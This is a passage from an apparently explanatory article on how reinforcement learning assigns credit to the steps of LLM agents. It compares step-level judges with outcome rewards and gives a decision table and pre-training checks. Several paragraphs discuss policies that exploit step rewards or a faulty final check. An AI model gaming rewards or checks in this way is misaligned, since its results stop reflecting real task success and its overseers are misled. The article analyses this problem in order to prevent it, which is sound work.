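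The ALFWorld question helped Jev by listing what counts as useful, such as going to a place the agent hasn't searched yet, and Fan and colleagues chose the WebShop question from four versions. Most WebShop test goals also appeared in training. On goals that didn't, success rose from 69.2% to 77.0%, but each method was trained only once. Both environments are simpler than a software project, where even the best judges usually misidentify where the first mistake occurred.

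A single score per step can also hide the fact that a step helps in one way and harms in another. Cancelling the old ticket completes part of the flight task, but doing it before booking the new seat breaks a requirement. *ProCAP* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses an LLM judge to label three things separately: whether the turn obeys the task's requirements, whether it uses what the agent already knows, and whether it makes progress. Progress adds 0.5 and misusing known information subtracts 0.6, so a turn that does both gets −0.1. A serious violation caps the credit at −0.9, whatever else the turn achieves. Separate programs cap the credit for failed calls and exact repeats.

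Compared with GRPO, this raised the average score over three agent benchmarks by 4.1 points for a 4-billion-parameter policy and by 9.9 points for a 9-billion-parameter one. The early cancellation would get low credit only if the judge detected the violation.

### The case for outcome rewards

Every step reward adds something the policy can exploit. An agent trained on outcomes can exploit a faulty final check, but it earns no reward for intermediate steps that only look productive. The rule that Fan and colleagues tested shows how quickly a plausible step reward can do harm. Fu and colleagues also had poor results when they rewarded segments that a Gemini model judged to be logically consistent. The success rate on short problems was only 32.9%, less than half that of outcome rewards, since logically correct reasoning may not lead towards the answer.

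Systematic errors in a step judge matter more than random ones. Random errors on 30% of steps largely average out over thousands of runs, but if the judge always scores searches slightly higher than purchases, every update pushes the policy toward searching.

Theory also gives some support to outcome rewards. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that the extra data needed to learn from outcome labels rather than step labels grows at most polynomially with the number of steps. The result assumes that the outcome is the sum of the step rewards and that the training data cover the states and actions that a good policy would reach.

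That assumption fails when a policy almost never succeeds, because its runs contain few examples of the later stages of the task. The result is therefore compatible with the exponential disadvantage that Fu and colleagues found for outcome rewards. The result also concerns how much information the labels contain, which GRPO may use poorly. If a policy already succeeds fairly often, more runs or a better training algorithm may help as much as step labels.

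### Choosing how to assign credit

The share of groups that contain both successes and failures is a better guide than the number of steps alone. With eight runs per task, that share is 94% at a 30% success rate and 15% at a 2% success rate.

| Situation | Method to try first |
|---|---|
| Short tasks, and most groups have mixed results | Outcome rewards with GRPO |
| Long tasks, and a program can measure progress | Changes in progress, plus a larger reward for success |
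| Long tasks with a reference solution | Credit for intermediate results, with full credit for any success |
| Long searches for a short known answer | TRACE |
| Runs often return to identical states, and some succeed | GiGPO |
| No progress measure, but a step judge that is reliable on the policy's own runs | Step judgements with a small weight, added to the outcome reward |
| No progress measure and no reliable judge | Outcome rewards on easier or shorter versions of the tasks |

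For coding tasks, the share of tests that pass is an obvious measure of progress, but it covers only what the tests check. For conversations, simulating how the dialogue might continue can help estimate what a reply contributes, though this takes much more compute than judging the step directly.

Before training with step credit, a developer should calculate it for a few hundred existing runs. Actions that finish the task should not score below average as a group, and adding a useless loop to a run should not increase its total credit. It also helps to check steps that were sensible but unlucky, such as a search that found nothing. If these steps get large penalties, averaging over more runs or lowering the weight on step credit will reduce the harm.

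As with conversations, the developer needs an independent measure of success during training. Chen and colleagues warn that training and evaluation can share a bias if they rely on the same assumptions about progress. If the independent measure stops improving, the developer should lower the weight of the step credit or return to outcome rewards.
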